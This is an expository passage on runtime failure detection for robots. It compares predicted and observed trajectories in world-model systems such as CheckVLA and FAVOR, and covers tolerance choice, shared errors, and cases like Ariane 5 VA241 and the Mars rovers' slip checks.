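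Features ought to help, because a well-trained encoder (the network that computes them) gives similar features for the same scene in different light. A common way to compare two feature vectors $u$ and $v$ is the *cosine distance*:

$$d(u,v) = 1 - \frac{u \cdot v}{\|u\|\,\|v\|}$$

It is 0 when the vectors point the same way and 1 when they are perpendicular.

In practice, comparing features instead of pixels has not been enough. *Future Anchored Verification and Online Recovery for World Action Models* (FAVOR) compares several detectors on LIBERO, a simulated benchmark of 40 manipulation tasks. Pixel difference reached an AUROC of 0.956 and feature distance 0.944, where AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen failed run gets a higher detector score than a randomly chosen successful one. With thresholds set to flag 5% of successful runs, pixel difference flagged 67.6% of the failures and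 feature distance 73.5%. A network trained to judge the same image pairs, given the robot's actions as well, flagged 97.1%. These percentages are consistent with as few as 34 failed runs, in which case feature distance caught only two more failures than pixel difference.

A bad check can also make a robot succeed less often than no check at all. *When to Trust Imagination* (Wang, Zhang et al., 2026) tested simple thresholds on the difference between predicted and observed images in RoboTwin, a set of 50 simulated tasks. In randomised scenes, a robot that executed 64 actions at a time without any check succeeded in 87.40% of runs. When it replanned every time the difference exceeded the threshold, it succeeded in 85.10% of runs if the images were compared by pixels and 85.44% if they were compared by features. The pixel check was also slow, taking 1.16 s each time, because the model first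 had to turn its internal prediction into an image.

Much of the change in a camera image comes from the robot's own movement. If the base turns left, everything in view shifts to the right. Past images alone don't determine whether the base will turn. *Action conditioning* means giving the predictor the planned commands as well as past images, so that it can account for this movement and the predicted and observed images differ only by changes the movement doesn't explain.

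### How CheckVLA works

Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *CheckVLA*, applied action conditioning to a simulated household robot that both drives around and handles objects. Its policy issues chunks of 50 actions, and the robot executes ten actions per second, so 5 s can pass before the policy processes another image. A separate monitor processes every image in the meantime:

1. A fixed encoder turns the newest image into features. From these and the commands still to come, a world model predicts the features of the next eight images.
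2. When the next image arrives, the monitor computes the cosine distance $d$ between its predicted and observed features. It then expresses $d$ as a number of standard deviations above or below the mean for successful runs.
3. A small network takes the last 32 of these values, together with details such as the position in the chunk, and outputs a risk between 0 and 1. One large value may only mean that something briefly blocked the camera, so the network learns to respond to values that persist or rise.
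4. The monitor compares the risk with a threshold that varies over the run. The researchers set it from successful runs, aiming for an unnecessary intervention in at most 5% of them ("Certifying a tolerance from recorded runs").
5. If the risk exceeds the threshold, the policy runs again and rewrites the rest of the chunk. This takes about 0.3 s, during which the robot executes three more of the old actions. The new chunk has to begin with the same three, which makes a sudden jump in the motion less likely.

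The rewritten chunk keeps less of the old plan when the alarm threshold is exceeded by a larger margin. The typical weight on the old plan was 0.78 in the mildest quarter of alarms and 0.08 in the most severe quarter. The policy can also use a small store of images from earlier in the task, since a cupboard the robot has already closed may be out of view when the policy writes a new chunk.

In an example from Liu and colleagues, an object slips in the gripper 1.5 s into a chunk. The risk exceeds the threshold at 2.0 s, and the new actions begin at 2.3 s. Without the monitor, the policy would not run again until 5.0 s.

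The world model restarts from every new image, so the monitor could miss slow drift, as a Kalman filter can. The 32 stored values cover 3.2 s, which helps if the drift makes every distance slightly larger than usual. But a distance has no direction, so 32 small errors that add up can produce the same values as 32 that cancel out. Restarting still worked better in tests than predicting the whole chunk from its start, which reduced the share of disturbances that the monitor detected in time from 77.9% to 62.8%.

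### What action conditioning adds

To measure detection, Liu and colleagues disturbed 1,080 simulated runs by pushing an object or the robot's base, briefly offsetting a joint, or moving an object. They counted an alarm as timely if it came after the disturbance began and early enough for new actions to start while at least one of the repairs they tested could still save the run. This is stricter than counting every alarm in a failed run, because it excludes alarms raised too late to help, such as after a cup has broken.

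| Detector | False alarms in successful runs | Timely detections |
|---|---|---|
| CheckVLA | 4.8% | 77.9% |
| World model without the actions | 5.3% | 48.6% |
| World model trained on shuffled actions | 5.1% | 37.9% |
| Classifier on the policy's features, once per chunk | 5.1% | 68.6% |
| The same classifier, at every image | 5.0% | 73.1% |

For the shuffled version, the researchers trained the model on images paired with the wrong actions. It had the same design and the same kinds of input, but it couldn't learn what each action does. Its poor result shows that the gain comes from the link between actions and their effects, not simply from a larger input.

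CheckVLA leads the world model without actions by 29 points, but its lead over other kinds of monitor is smaller. The classifier, which uses features that the policy computes anyway, comes within 10 points when it runs once per chunk. Running it at every image narrows the gap to 5 points but requires about 382 extra policy evaluations per run. Each evaluation takes roughly a third of a second, which is too slow for a robot that acts every 0.1 s. Much of CheckVLA's practical advantage is therefore speed, since its monitor almost always finishes within 17 ms.

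The researchers also tested whether the finished world model uses the actions it receives. From the same simulated state, they executed the planned action and an altered one, such as opening the gripper instead of closing it, and checked whether the model's two predictions matched the right outcomes. The model clearly uses the actions, since its predictions matched in 79.5% of pairs, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

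Harmless changes caused few extra alarms. The system intervened in 6.5% of runs with slight camera shake, brief occlusion, a changed background or small displacements that corrected themselves, compared with 4.8% of ordinary successful runs. Without training on harmless deviations, the risk network intervened in 14.8% of runs with these changes.

The results were more mixed in runs without injected disturbances. In a quarter of these, the policy's own uncertainty was low while the monitor's risk was high, and this quarter contained 48.4% of all failures. The monitor therefore detects many failures that the policy's uncertainty would not reveal. By the same figures, however, about 24% of the successful runs had a risk above the threshold, nearly five times the target. Liu and colleagues drew these runs from scenes they had kept out of training, so a threshold that holds in one set of runs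 may not hold in another.

### How much success comes from the check

The main benchmark is RoboCasa365, which has 365 simulated household tasks in 2,500 kitchens. Liu and colleagues trained the policy on human demonstrations of 300 tasks and tested it on 50. Replanning at fixed intervals succeeded in 27.6% of runs and CheckVLA in 36.1%, with almost the same number of policy calls. The researchers added the parts one at a time:

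| System | Success | Policy calls per run |
|---|---|---|
| Every chunk executed to the end | 23.1% | 7.8 |
| Replanning at fixed intervals | 27.6% | 10.1 |
| Replanning when the monitor raises an alarm | 31.5% | 10.0 |
| Adjusting the rewrite to the size of the exceedance | 34.1% | 10.0 |
| Adding the store of earlier images | 36.1% | 10.2 |

Periodic replanning, which replans more often but at times unrelated to what went wrong, added 4.5 points. The full system added another 8.5, of which 3.9 came from the monitor's timing, 2.6 from the adjusted rewrites and 2.0 from the stored images. The researchers added the parts in only one order, and another order might divide the gain differently.

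The paper's count of rewrites is hard to reconcile with this table. CheckVLA put a rewritten chunk into effect in only 4.8% of 1,500 benchmark runs, an average of 0.06 rewrites per run. Rewrites in 4.8% of runs can't raise the success rate by more than 4.8 points, yet the verified trigger is 8.4 points better than executing every chunk to the end. An average of 0.06 rewrites is also too few to account for more than two extra policy calls per run. Unless the count uses a different definition, one of these figures must be wrong, and the 3.9-point gain is provisional until someone resolves the discrepancy.

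Success rates also varied widely by task around the 36.1% average. CheckVLA completed 63.7% of runs on single-step tasks it was trained on, 30.9% on familiar multi-step tasks, and 10.2% on unfamiliar multi-step tasks. All of these results are from simulation.

Liu and colleagues had annotators examine 140 disturbed runs that still failed. A missed or late alarm was the main cause in 31.4% of them, and in another 18.6% the world model could not interpret a scene with occlusion or contact. In 23.6%, the situation was physically beyond repair before new actions could start, and in 14.3% the policy made an error that a correct alarm could not have fixed. Better detection would help with about half of these failures, while most of the rest would need faster or better repairs.

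### FAVOR's strong detector and small gains

*Future Anchored Verification and Online Recovery for World Action Models* (FAVOR) uses a world-action model that first predicts images and then computes the actions that should produce them. FAVOR keeps four predicted images from each chunk of 16 actions, one for the end of every four actions. A verifier network compares the features of each small patch in the observed image with those of the same patch in the predicted image. It combines this comparison with the actions the robot has just executed and the earlier comparisons in the chunk to give a score.

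If the score exceeds the threshold, the robot drops the rest of the chunk and uses the predicted image as its recovery goal. A vision-language model receives the predicted image, the current image and the task, and writes one short instruction, such as "pick up the orange juice bottle". The robot follows this instruction for up to 64 actions, stopping early if the vision-language model judges that the robot has restored the predicted state, and then returns to the original task.

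The verifier separates failed and successful LIBERO runs almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.992. Task success barely changed, either on LIBERO or on LIBERO-Plus, which varies the scenes and camera images of the same tasks:

| System | LIBERO | LIBERO-Plus |
|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 97.85% | 72.60% |
| Replanning with the original instruction after an alarm | 97.92% | 72.60% |
| Corrective instruction written without the predicted image | 98.02% | 72.53% |
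| Full FAVOR | 98.10% | 72.98% |

The full system reduced failures from 86 to 76 in 4,000 runs on LIBERO and added about six successes in 1,698 runs on LIBERO-Plus. Gains this small could be due to chance.

The base model failed only 86 times on LIBERO, which left little room for improvement. It failed about 465 times on LIBERO-Plus, so the small gain there needs another explanation. The verifier may be worse on LIBERO-Plus, which the researchers didn't test because they compared detectors only on LIBERO. They also used an alarm threshold of 0.9 on LIBERO-Plus instead of 0.5, which makes alarms rarer.

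Another part of the explanation is that AUROC ignores timing. The test uses each run's highest score, so a score that jumps after the bottle has rolled off the table counts as much as one that jumps while the robot could still catch it. *Future Anchored Verification and Online Recovery for World Action Models* acknowledges that the score may peak only after an error has become irreversible. FAVOR has no metric like CheckVLA's timely detection rate, which would show how often this happens.

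False alarms also matter more when failures are rare. At the operating point used to compare detectors, the verifier catches 97.1% of failures and flags about 5% of successes. Across all 4,000 LIBERO runs, that would be about 84 correct alarms and 196 false ones. Each false alarm interrupts a run that would have succeeded, and a few interruptions that make the run fail would cancel out many of the rescues.

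The repair is probably the weakest part. Replanning after the same alarms prevented only about 3 of the 86 failures, so stopping the robot at the right moment did little without a good next step. Corrective instructions helped slightly more, but the model's output depends very little on the instruction. When the image was held constant, even deleting the instruction hardly changed which parts of the image the model used. In one example, "pick up the cup" had almost no effect on the predicted images at the normal setting, and the predicted arm grasped the cup only after the researchers amplified the instruction's influence fivefold. FAVOR also intervenes only once per run, so a robot that drops the cup a second time gets no more help.

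### Other ways to compare

*VLA-Corrector* (Pan, Pan et al., 2026) compares changes in image features instead of whole images. A small network predicts how the features should change after an action, and the monitor computes the cosine distance between the predicted and actual changes. This removes most of the static background from the comparison. But cosine distance ignores the size of a change, so if a drawer starts to open and then jams, the features may change in the right direction and the distance may stay low.

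VLA-Corrector sets its threshold during the run, adding a multiple of the typical spread of the monitor's recent scores to their median. The monitor intervenes only if several scores in a row exceed the threshold. Such a threshold adapts to noisier scenes, but it also rises when a mismatch grows slowly, because the mismatch raises the median.

After an alarm, the robot drops its remaining actions and replans, with a correction that steers the new actions against the deviation. On RoboTwin, this raised success from 65.4% to 73.1%. Pan and colleagues also tested a robot that replanned more often, using the same computing time per step, and it reached 69.4%. More frequent replanning could therefore account for about half of the gain, much as it did in the CheckVLA experiment. The other half comes from the combination of timing and steering, but this comparison doesn't show how much each contributes.

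The verifier in *When to Trust Imagination* uses the newest camera image, the predicted images, the remaining actions and the instruction to estimate whether those actions will still work, instead of applying a fixed distance threshold. The robot replans if the verifier's confidence falls below 0.5. Wang and colleagues trained the verifier on successful runs and on failed or deliberately corrupted ones, so it can learn to ignore a large but harmless difference and react to a slight shift that would ruin the next grasp. In the randomised RoboTwin scenes, it raised the success rate from 87.40% without checks to 88.20%, whereas the simple thresholds had lowered it. Each check takes 0.015 s.

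The gain was larger on a real two-armed Unitree G1D robot. Over six tasks, average success rose by 13.33% compared with executing 64 actions at a time without checks, but tasks took 2.33 s longer. Compared with replanning every 16 actions, average success rose by 9.17% and tasks took about half as long. Real motors and contacts vary more than simulated ones, so a fixed plan is more likely to go wrong and checking it helps more.

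| System | What it compares | When it intervenes | Response | Real robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CheckVLA | Predicted and observed features, given the planned actions | Risk over the last 3.2 s exceeds a threshold | Rewrites the rest of the chunk | No |
| FAVOR | Predicted and observed images, with the executed actions | Score at every fourth action exceeds a threshold | Follows a corrective instruction, then resumes | No |
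| VLA-Corrector | Predicted and actual changes in features | Several high scores in a row | Replans and steers against the deviation | Yes, an AgileX PiPER arm |
| *When to Trust Imagination* | Newest image with predicted images, remaining actions and instruction | Confidence falls below 0.5 | Replans | Yes, a Unitree G1D |

According to the survey by Wang and colleagues, Foresight detects failures in long tasks by monitoring a world model's internal features. It learns only from whether each run succeeded, so people don't have to label when each failure began. A related system, AdaReP, handles the response by deciding whether the robot can keep using a stored plan, and it adjusts its tolerance to the current mismatch.

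*ReAP* (Liu, Qing and colleagues, 2026) adds a forecast. One part of its monitor judges the current image, and the other predicts from the proposed actions how risky the situation will soon become. The forecast is made before the robot carries out those actions, so it isn't post-execution verification, but it can bring the alarm forward. In simulated runs of the policy OpenVLA, the first alarm came on average 45% of the way through a failed run when the monitor used only the current image, and 33% of the way through with both parts. These averages count a missed failure as an alarm at the end of the run. *ReAP* also tests the monitor on a real robot in three tasks.

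Some failures hardly show in images. A plug can look fully inserted while the robot is pressing it against the edge of the socket. FAWAM, another system in the survey by Wang and colleagues, predicts the forces and torques at the end of the arm because unexpected contact changes them even when the image looks right.

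## What agreement and disagreement show

The trajectories can agree even when the action fails, and disagree when it succeeds. With the 10 mm tolerance from the cup example, there are four possible outcomes:

| | The cup ends up in the basket | The cup does not end up in the basket |
|---|---|---|
| The trajectories agree | The cup comes down 2 mm off its path and stands in the basket | The cup slips from the fingers before the descent, and the empty gripper follows its path exactly |
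| The trajectories disagree | A bump pushes the cup 15 mm aside, and it passes the rim with 10 mm to spare | The cup drifts 25 mm aside and lands on the rim |

Stopping the arm after the bump would lose some time by interrupting a descent that was going to succeed. The alarm is still informative, since something did push the arm.

The slipped cup is more dangerous because nothing stops the robot. The joint angles, and so the computed gripper position, are the same whether or not the fingers hold a cup. The tracking error may even shrink, because the arm has less weight to carry. Position readings can also look normal while a stiff arm presses hard against something it has hit (see "Choosing the size of a tolerance").

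How much agreement tells us depends on how often the trajectories would also agree after a failure. Suppose the arm drops 2% of its cups, and the gripper's path stays within tolerance in 99% of descents, with or without a cup. By Bayes' rule, the chance that the cup is missing after a match is

$$\frac{0.02 \times 0.99}{0.02 \times 0.99 + 0.98 \times 0.99} = 0.02$$

The chance of a missing cup is still 2%, the same as before the check. The gripper's opening is far more informative because the fingers stop at the width of the cup if they hold one and close completely if they don't. If the opening matches its prediction in 98% of descents with a cup and 1% of descents without one, a match reduces the chance of a missing cup to about 1 in 4,800. A useful check must therefore include a quantity that the failure would change.

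### Errors that cancel

Even a well-chosen quantity can mislead, because the measured trajectory is an estimate that depends on assumptions about the robot and its surroundings. Let $x$ be the true position, $b$ the error in the measurement and $q$ the error in the prediction:

$$x_{\text{measured}} = x + b \qquad x_{\text{predicted}} = x + q \qquad e = b - q$$

The divergence error $e$ is small if $b$ and $q$ are both small, but also if they are large and nearly equal. Any error that the measurement and prediction share cancels in the subtraction.

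If an arm's base stands 8 mm from its assumed position, the software's predicted and measured gripper positions are both wrong by the same 8 mm. The software uses the assumed base position both to predict the gripper's path and to convert joint angles into a measured position, so the difference $e$ between the two results is zero. An external camera can reveal the offset because its measurement doesn't depend on that assumption.

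An outdated map can do the same. If someone moves the basket 40 mm after the robot has mapped the table, the arm can still reach the mapped position exactly. Software that looks up the basket's position in the same map will then confirm that the cup is above the basket.

In *Silent Failures in Physical AI*, Or (2026), who heads a company called STATE16, uses the term *silent failure* for cases in which a system acts with high apparent confidence on a wrong or incomplete picture of the world. The software keeps running and reports no error. In one of his examples, a warehouse robot plans a shortcut through an aisle that looks clear on an outdated map, and the low-level controller accepts the command because it relies on the same map. He argues for checking the evidence about the world before the robot moves. A check after the move would also miss the error if it used the same map.

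Learned systems can share errors in less visible ways. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) warn in *Towards Safe World Models* that using a single model to produce both the actions and the predicted future can lead to "common-mode failure", in which several parts fail from one cause. For example, an encoder might give nearly the same features for a full gripper and an empty one, so the observed features would match the predicted ones even after the cup had fallen.

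### Ariane 5 flight VA241

On 25 January 2018, Ariane 5 flight VA241 took off from French Guiana. The rocket had two inertial units, which measure rotation and acceleration so that the onboard computer can calculate the rocket's position and heading. These calculations need a correct starting direction. According to ESA's *Action plan approved for next Ariane 5 launches* (2018), the mission required an alignment angle of 70°, but both units received 90°, the usual value for flights of this kind. The rocket flew 20° too far south from the first seconds.

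The independent inquiry found no fault in the rocket itself, and Arianespace (2018) summarised the analysis as showing that the launcher and its flight program "operated perfectly". The published findings don't show how closely the onboard estimate matched the planned trajectory, but they suggest that the two agreed. If the guidance software had calculated a 20° error in direction, it would have commanded a correction.

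The second inertial unit could not help because it had the same wrong angle as the first. Duplicating a sensor protects against a fault in one copy but not against a wrong value given to both.

The final orbit is also consistent with a shared error in direction, which would turn the whole flight path sideways and change its direction much more than its height or speed. The orbit's lowest and highest points were very close to the targets of 249 km and 45,234 km, but it was tilted 20° from the equator instead of 3°.

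The rocket lost contact with the ground 9 minutes and 26 seconds into the flight. SpaceNews reported that the alarm came when the rocket left the view of the ground station monitoring its intended path. The station's location did not depend on the alignment angle, so the loss of contact was an independent but late sign of trouble. A 20° error puts a rocket about 3.4 km to one side after 10 km of horizontal travel, so comparing the plan with a position measured from the ground could have revealed the deviation much sooner.

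The mistake had also passed the checks before launch. ESA said the simulator test before each launch left a few parameters unverified "because of their nature", and the commission recommended more end-to-end verification of mission-specific values. Such checks need to get the correct angle from a source other than the document that contains the mistake.

Both satellites were healthy and could reach their final orbits with their own engines, at the cost of extra fuel.

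### How NASA's Mars rovers check for slip

NASA's Opportunity rover had a similar problem in February 2004, when it tried to climb the slope of the crater where it had landed. One turn of its wheels covers 80 cm on firm ground, so four turns should have carried it 320 cm. Mobility lead Randy Lindemann said in an account carried by SpaceNews that the wheels slipped and the rover moved only about 160 cm. The onboard odometer still read 320 cm because it also counted wheel turns, and it would have read the same if the rover had not moved at all.

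The rovers could measure their movement independently with *visual odometry*. The software finds distinctive points on the ground in a pair of camera images, finds them again after a short drive, and calculates how far the rover has moved. Comparing this distance with the commanded one gives the slip:

$$\text{slip} = 1 - \frac{\text{distance measured by camera}}{\text{distance commanded}}$$

For the climb in the crater, the slip was $1 - 160/320$, or 50%.

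Visual odometry was slow on the rovers' 20 MHz processor. Biesiadecki (2007) gives a top speed of 124 m/h when the rovers only counted wheel turns and 10 m/h when they used visual odometry. Opportunity therefore drove long stretches without it on the plains, where the ground had seemed safe.

On 26 April 2005, the Mars rover Opportunity drove into a sand ripple that the team later named Purgatory. *Two Years of Visual Odometry on the Mars Exploration Rovers*, by Maimone, Cheng and Matthies, reports that the wheels turned far enough to cover 50 m on open ground, but the churned tracks were only 2 m long. Even at top speed, that much turning would have taken about 24 minutes. The wheels sank more than 10 cm, according to *Looking Back at 'Purgatory Dune'* (2005) from JPL, the NASA laboratory that operates the rovers. JPL needed more than five weeks to free Opportunity. Its *NASA's Opportunity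 Rover Rolls Free on Mars* states that the wheels turned through 192 m before the rover had moved one metre, a slip of about 99.5%.

The team then introduced a *slip check*. On sandy ground, Opportunity could drive at most 5 m while measuring distance by counting wheel turns. It then drove another 20 cm using visual odometry and stopped if it had made too little progress.

In early October 2005, this check stopped a planned 45 m drive. SpaceRef's *NASA Mars Exploration Rover Status 12 October 2005* (2005) reports 44.5% slip after the first 5 m, above the 40% limit. The front wheels had sunk only 4 to 5 cm, and the rover backed out two Martian days later, whereas escaping from Purgatory had taken 39 Martian days.

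The slip limit varied with the drive. During a careful approach to Purgatory in June 2005, the team set it to 30%. Opportunity then moved 17.1 cm of a commanded 25 cm, a slip of 32% according to SpaceRef, and did not attempt the next movement.

Slip checks limit how deep the wheels can dig, but they don't prevent a rover from getting stuck. The Planetary Society's *Mars Exploration Rovers Update* reports that Opportunity partly buried its wheels again in May 2006 before its software ended the drive. The lead scientist, Steve Squyres, said the episode was "not as bad" as Purgatory.

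The camera measurement was also not completely independent of the wheels. The software used the wheel count to estimate where a point from the first image would appear in the second. If the image comparison failed, the software kept its existing position estimate, which normally came from the wheels. Slip calculated from that estimate would be 0%, the same as for a drive without slip. The software therefore has to report failed measurements separately, and the drivers could limit how many failures they accepted. Maimone and colleagues report 828 successful comparisons in 875 attempts on Opportunity, a failure rate of about 5%.

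### What can cause a mismatch

When the trajectories do disagree, the divergence error alone does not reveal the cause. The rover missions provide examples of four possibilities:

- *The model was wrong.* A prediction of 320 cm from four wheel turns ignored slip on the slope. The engineers had measured slip in sand on Earth, and later in February 2004 they used those measurements to plan a 15 m drive. Opportunity ended less than 0.5 m from its target. Lindemann estimated that without this correction, the miss could have been as large as 2.6 m.
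- *The robot did not receive the command that the prediction assumed.* On the 156th Martian day of one rover's mission, the team failed to deliver the intended commands because of an incorrect time conversion, according to SpaceRef. Settings can go wrong too. In Mars and Me's *Opportunity Sol 789 (Spirit Sol 809)* (2011), a rover driver recalls setting a slip limit of 70% and finding that the rover had actually used about 52%.
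- *The environment had changed or differed from what the prediction assumed.* Opportunity's twin, Spirit, reached 100% slip on a 16° slope. A few metres further on, it slipped only 20% on a steeper slope of 19°, although Biesiadecki reports no visible difference in the ground.
- *The measurement was wrong.* On one drive, Opportunity's software tracked points on the rover's own shadow. The shadow moves with the rover, so tracking it can make a moving rover appear to stand still. Another drive covered about 10 m of a planned 16 m because visual odometry gave a couple of false results, as Mars and Me's *Opportunity Sol 521 (Spirit Sol 542)* (2010) describes.

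Deliberately falsified measurements can also defeat the comparison, by hiding a real mismatch or creating a false one.

To find the cause, the robot needs an observation that would come out differently under each explanation. Suppose a small wheeled robot receives a command to drive straight at 0.20 m/s. It has encoders that count wheel turns and a *lidar*, a sensor that measures distances with laser light. The lidar readings show that the robot is approaching a box at only 0.10 m/s. The encoders and an overhead camera can narrow down the reason:

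| Speed from encoders | Speed from lidar | Speed from overhead camera | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 m/s | 0.10 m/s | 0.10 m/s | The wheels are slipping |
| 0.20 m/s | 0.10 m/s | 0.20 m/s | The lidar is wrong, or the box is moving away |
| 0.10 m/s | 0.10 m/s | 0.10 m/s | The motors did not carry out the expected command |

Identifying the cause of a disagreement may take one more observation. Measuring the distance to a fixed wall shows whether the lidar is faulty or the box is moving. A log of the commands that reached the motors shows whether the problem is in command delivery or in the motors. If the wheels are slipping, the robot can repeat the drive on a floor where the model used to be accurate. If it still slips, the wheels have probably worn and the model is out of date; otherwise, the new floor is the likely cause. Whether to revise the model is a separate decision, covered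 in "What to do when the tolerance is exceeded".

### A TurtleBot3 and its digital twin

In *A Digital Twin Enabled Runtime Analysis and Mitigation for Autonomous Robots* (2025), Boudjadar and Frasheri automated part of this diagnosis for a TurtleBot3, a small wheeled robot with a lidar. They wanted the robot to cope with an obstructed lidar and with floors of unknown friction and density. The robot sent its data to a *digital twin*, a software model that ran on a remote computer and tracked the robot's state.

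The researchers didn't trust the encoders for speed because the wheels can spin in place. Instead, the twin calculated the actual speed from the shrinking distance to a fixed obstacle straight ahead. If $a(t)$ is this distance and readings arrive every $\delta$ = 0.2 s, then on a straight drive

$$v_{\text{actual}} = \frac{a(t) - a(t+\delta)}{\delta}$$

If the distance falls from 2.00 m to 1.98 m between readings, the speed is 0.10 m/s.

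One automatic monitor compared this speed with the expected speed, and another checked that the robot kept a safe distance from obstacles. Three more checked that the lidar distances were within the sensor's range of 0.14 to 3.5 m, were consistent between neighbouring angles, and changed by no more than the robot could have travelled between readings.

Together, these tests can help distinguish wheel slip from a bad lidar measurement. If the speeds disagree while the lidar data look normal, wheel slip is a likely explanation. A large block of zeros suggests that the lidar is obstructed. But an obstacle that slowly moves away can produce normal-looking data and a low calculated speed, so it would look like slip.

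The lidar tests are also less independent than they seem, because the limit on how much a distance may change depends on a speed calculated from the lidar data. On a straight drive, the reading directly ahead automatically passes if the change and the speed are both calculated from the same two readings.

Filling in missing data can create another loop. When an obstruction blocks part of the lidar, the twin takes the last good distance and subtracts how far the robot should have moved since. It calculates that movement from the speed, which it calculates from the distance straight ahead. Suppose the robot is 2.00 m from a wall and moving at 0.20 m/s when something blocks the forward beams, and at the same moment it reaches a soft floor and slows to 0.05 m/s. If the twin keeps using the last known speed, it estimates a distance of 1.80 m after one second, while the true distance is 1.95 m.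 Calculating the speed from the estimated distances gives 0.20 m/s again, so the speed monitor detects no mismatch. On a steep downhill slope, the same loop could hide that the robot is speeding up and is closer to the wall than the twin estimates. A sensor on the robot that directly measured movement over the floor would break the loop, as visual odometry did for the rovers.

Boudjadar and Frasheri report that their monitors allowed 70% of uncertainties to be corrected in time. They mention testing on a spongy floor and a steep slope but don't mention an obstructed lidar, so the figure is weak evidence about obstruction. It also measures corrections, not correct diagnoses. This matters because the twin can respond either by changing the robot's speed or by replacing its lidar readings. If a wrong diagnosis led it to replace good readings, it could erase a real obstacle from the data the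 robot uses to steer.

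## Choosing the size of a tolerance

A tolerance smaller than the divergence of ordinary successful runs will stop movements that would have succeeded. One that is too large will raise the alarm too late, when the robot no longer has room to avoid harm. Usable values lie between these two limits, and some movements have no usable value. The 10 mm tolerance in the cup example was only an assumption, and it is too large for a descent at full speed.

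### The room needed to stop

The cup passes the rim with 25 mm to spare on every side, but the tolerance can't use all of that, because the arm keeps moving for a while after the cup crosses it. Suppose the measured position can be wrong by 3 mm, the arm starts braking 40 ms after the crossing, and it slows down at 2 m/s². If $c$ is the clearance, $m$ the measurement error, $v$ the speed, $t_r$ the reaction time and $a$ the deceleration, the largest safe tolerance is

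$$\varepsilon_{\max} = c - m - v\,t_r - \frac{v^2}{2a}$$

| | At 0.2 m/s | At 0.1 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| Clearance | 25 mm | 25 mm |
| Measurement error | −3 mm | −3 mm |
| Travel during the reaction time | −8 mm | −4 mm |
| Travel while braking | −10 mm | −2.5 mm |
| Left for the tolerance | 4 mm | 15.5 mm |

Halving the speed allows a tolerance almost four times as large, mainly because the braking distance falls to a quarter. With a 10 mm tolerance at full speed, the cup could end up 31 mm from its predicted path, which is 6 mm too far. The same tolerance is safe at speeds up to about 0.15 m/s.

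This calculation assumes the worst case, in which the cup is heading straight for the rim at the arm's full speed when it crosses the tolerance. A wrong command could cause that. In the earlier example of steady drift, the cup moves sideways at only about 18 mm/s. It would drift less than 2 mm further before the arm stopped, so even a 20 mm tolerance would keep it clear of the rim. The alarm would have to come while the cup was at least 18 mm above the rim, because the arm descends that far while stopping. An engineer who knows that slow drift is the only likely fault can use the 20 mm tolerance, but otherwise 4 mm is the safe choice.

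The measurement error has to include error in the basket's position as well as the cup's. If the robot may also have misjudged the basket's position by 5 mm, no margin is left at full speed.

The 40 ms reaction time is realistic only if the software checks positions frequently. If it compares them only at the end of each 0.5 s chunk, the cup could travel 100 mm between checks, and no tolerance would be small enough in the worst case. A check after the arm has stopped needs no allowance for reaction or braking, but it can prevent only the harm that the next action would cause, such as opening the gripper while the cup is on the rim.

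### The spread of ordinary runs

Wen and Wang (2026), in *D-World*, estimated ordinary variation on a real two-armed robot that handled towels and a toaster. Their system predicts the motion for each action chunk in a simulated copy of the scene and compares it with the measured motion. They derived a tolerance of 6.6 mm for the gripper's position from records of movements that touched nothing. To detect contact, the system simulates the same commands with nothing in the way and treats any deviation from that path larger than the tolerance as resistance.

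The tolerance for the depth cameras is the larger of 2% of the distance from the camera and a noise estimate from two images of the still scene. At half a metre, the recorded noise levels give tolerances between 10 and 25 mm, so a bread slice whose measured depth is 15 mm off could pass in one observation and fail in another. Moving the camera closer would tighten the tolerance.

Later runs may vary more than the recorded ones, so a tolerance needs some margin above the observed spread. Choosing a margin that keeps false alarms rare over many checks is a statistical problem (see "Certifying a tolerance from recorded runs").

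While the robot is moving, Wen and Wang use much wider limits. A 3 cm deviation raises an alert, and the robot then can't continue with a stored plan until the planning model has received the new measurements. Only a 10 cm deviation stops the arm. These limits can catch large failures in open space, but they would not protect the cup, which reaches the rim at 25 mm.

### Choosing a value between the limits

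If there is a wide range of usable values, the best choice depends on the cost of each kind of mistake. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards the Harness of Embodied Agents*, give a formula for a robot that checks each step and repeats it if the check reports a failure. Let $p$ be the chance that one attempt succeeds, $\alpha$ the chance that the check gives the right verdict, and $k$ the number of attempts allowed. The chance that the step ends in a real success is

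$$p^* = p\,\alpha\,\frac{1-r^k}{1-r}, \qquad r = p(1-\alpha) + (1-p)\alpha$$

where $r$ is the chance that an attempt leads to a retry. With $p$ = 0.85 and five attempts, a 95% accurate check raises the success rate of a step to 99%. Over ten steps, the success rate rises from 20% to 91%. A check that is no better than a coin toss lowers the rate for a single step to 82%, which is worse than having no check.

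The formula uses one accuracy for both kinds of mistake, but changing a tolerance usually reduces one kind and increases the other. Suppose a tight tolerance flags 20% of good attempts and misses 5% of failures, while a loose one flags 5% of good attempts and misses 20% of failures. Extending the formula to separate error rates gives a success rate over ten steps of 87% for the tight tolerance and 69% for the loose one, even though the tight tolerance gives more wrong verdicts overall because most attempts are good. The tight tolerance does better because a false alarm only leads to another attempt, whereas a missed failure spoils the task. It needs about 1.45 attempts per step, compared with 1.19 for the loose one.

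This advantage holds only if the robot can repeat a step without making things worse. If every new attempt might knock the basket over, false alarms can do damage. The formula also treats attempts as independent, which is wrong if the robot makes the same mistake each time.

### When no tolerance fits

Suppose healthy descents stray by up to 6 mm, but the stopping calculation allows only 4 mm. A 5 mm tolerance would stop some healthy descents and still catch the worst faults too late. Raising it to 6 mm would end the false alarms, but the arm might hit the rim before it could stop.

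The simplest remedy is to slow down. At 0.15 m/s, the largest safe tolerance is about 10 mm, and the descent takes only 0.7 s longer. Braking twice as hard at the original speed would increase the tolerance by 5 mm, although the jolt could make the cup slip. Halving the reaction time would increase it by 4 mm.

The designer can also reduce the variation. If most of the 6 mm comes from the arm lagging behind its prediction, retraining the model on recent runs should help. A separate tolerance for sideways error should also help, because the lag doesn't affect that error. If none of this is enough, the descent needs protection that doesn't depend on a position check, such as a wider basket or a contact sensor.

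### How a position tolerance limits force

Many arm controllers behave like a spring between the commanded position and the actual one. If an obstacle holds the gripper back, the arm pushes harder as the gap between the two grows:

$$\text{force} = \text{stiffness} \times \text{displacement}$$

A tolerance on tracking error also limits the force an arm can apply, but the limit depends on the arm's stiffness. If an obstacle holds a soft arm with a stiffness of 2,000 N/m 10 mm from its commanded position, the arm pushes with 20 N. At the same distance, a stiff arm with 20,000 N/m pushes with 200 N, about the weight of a 20 kg object.

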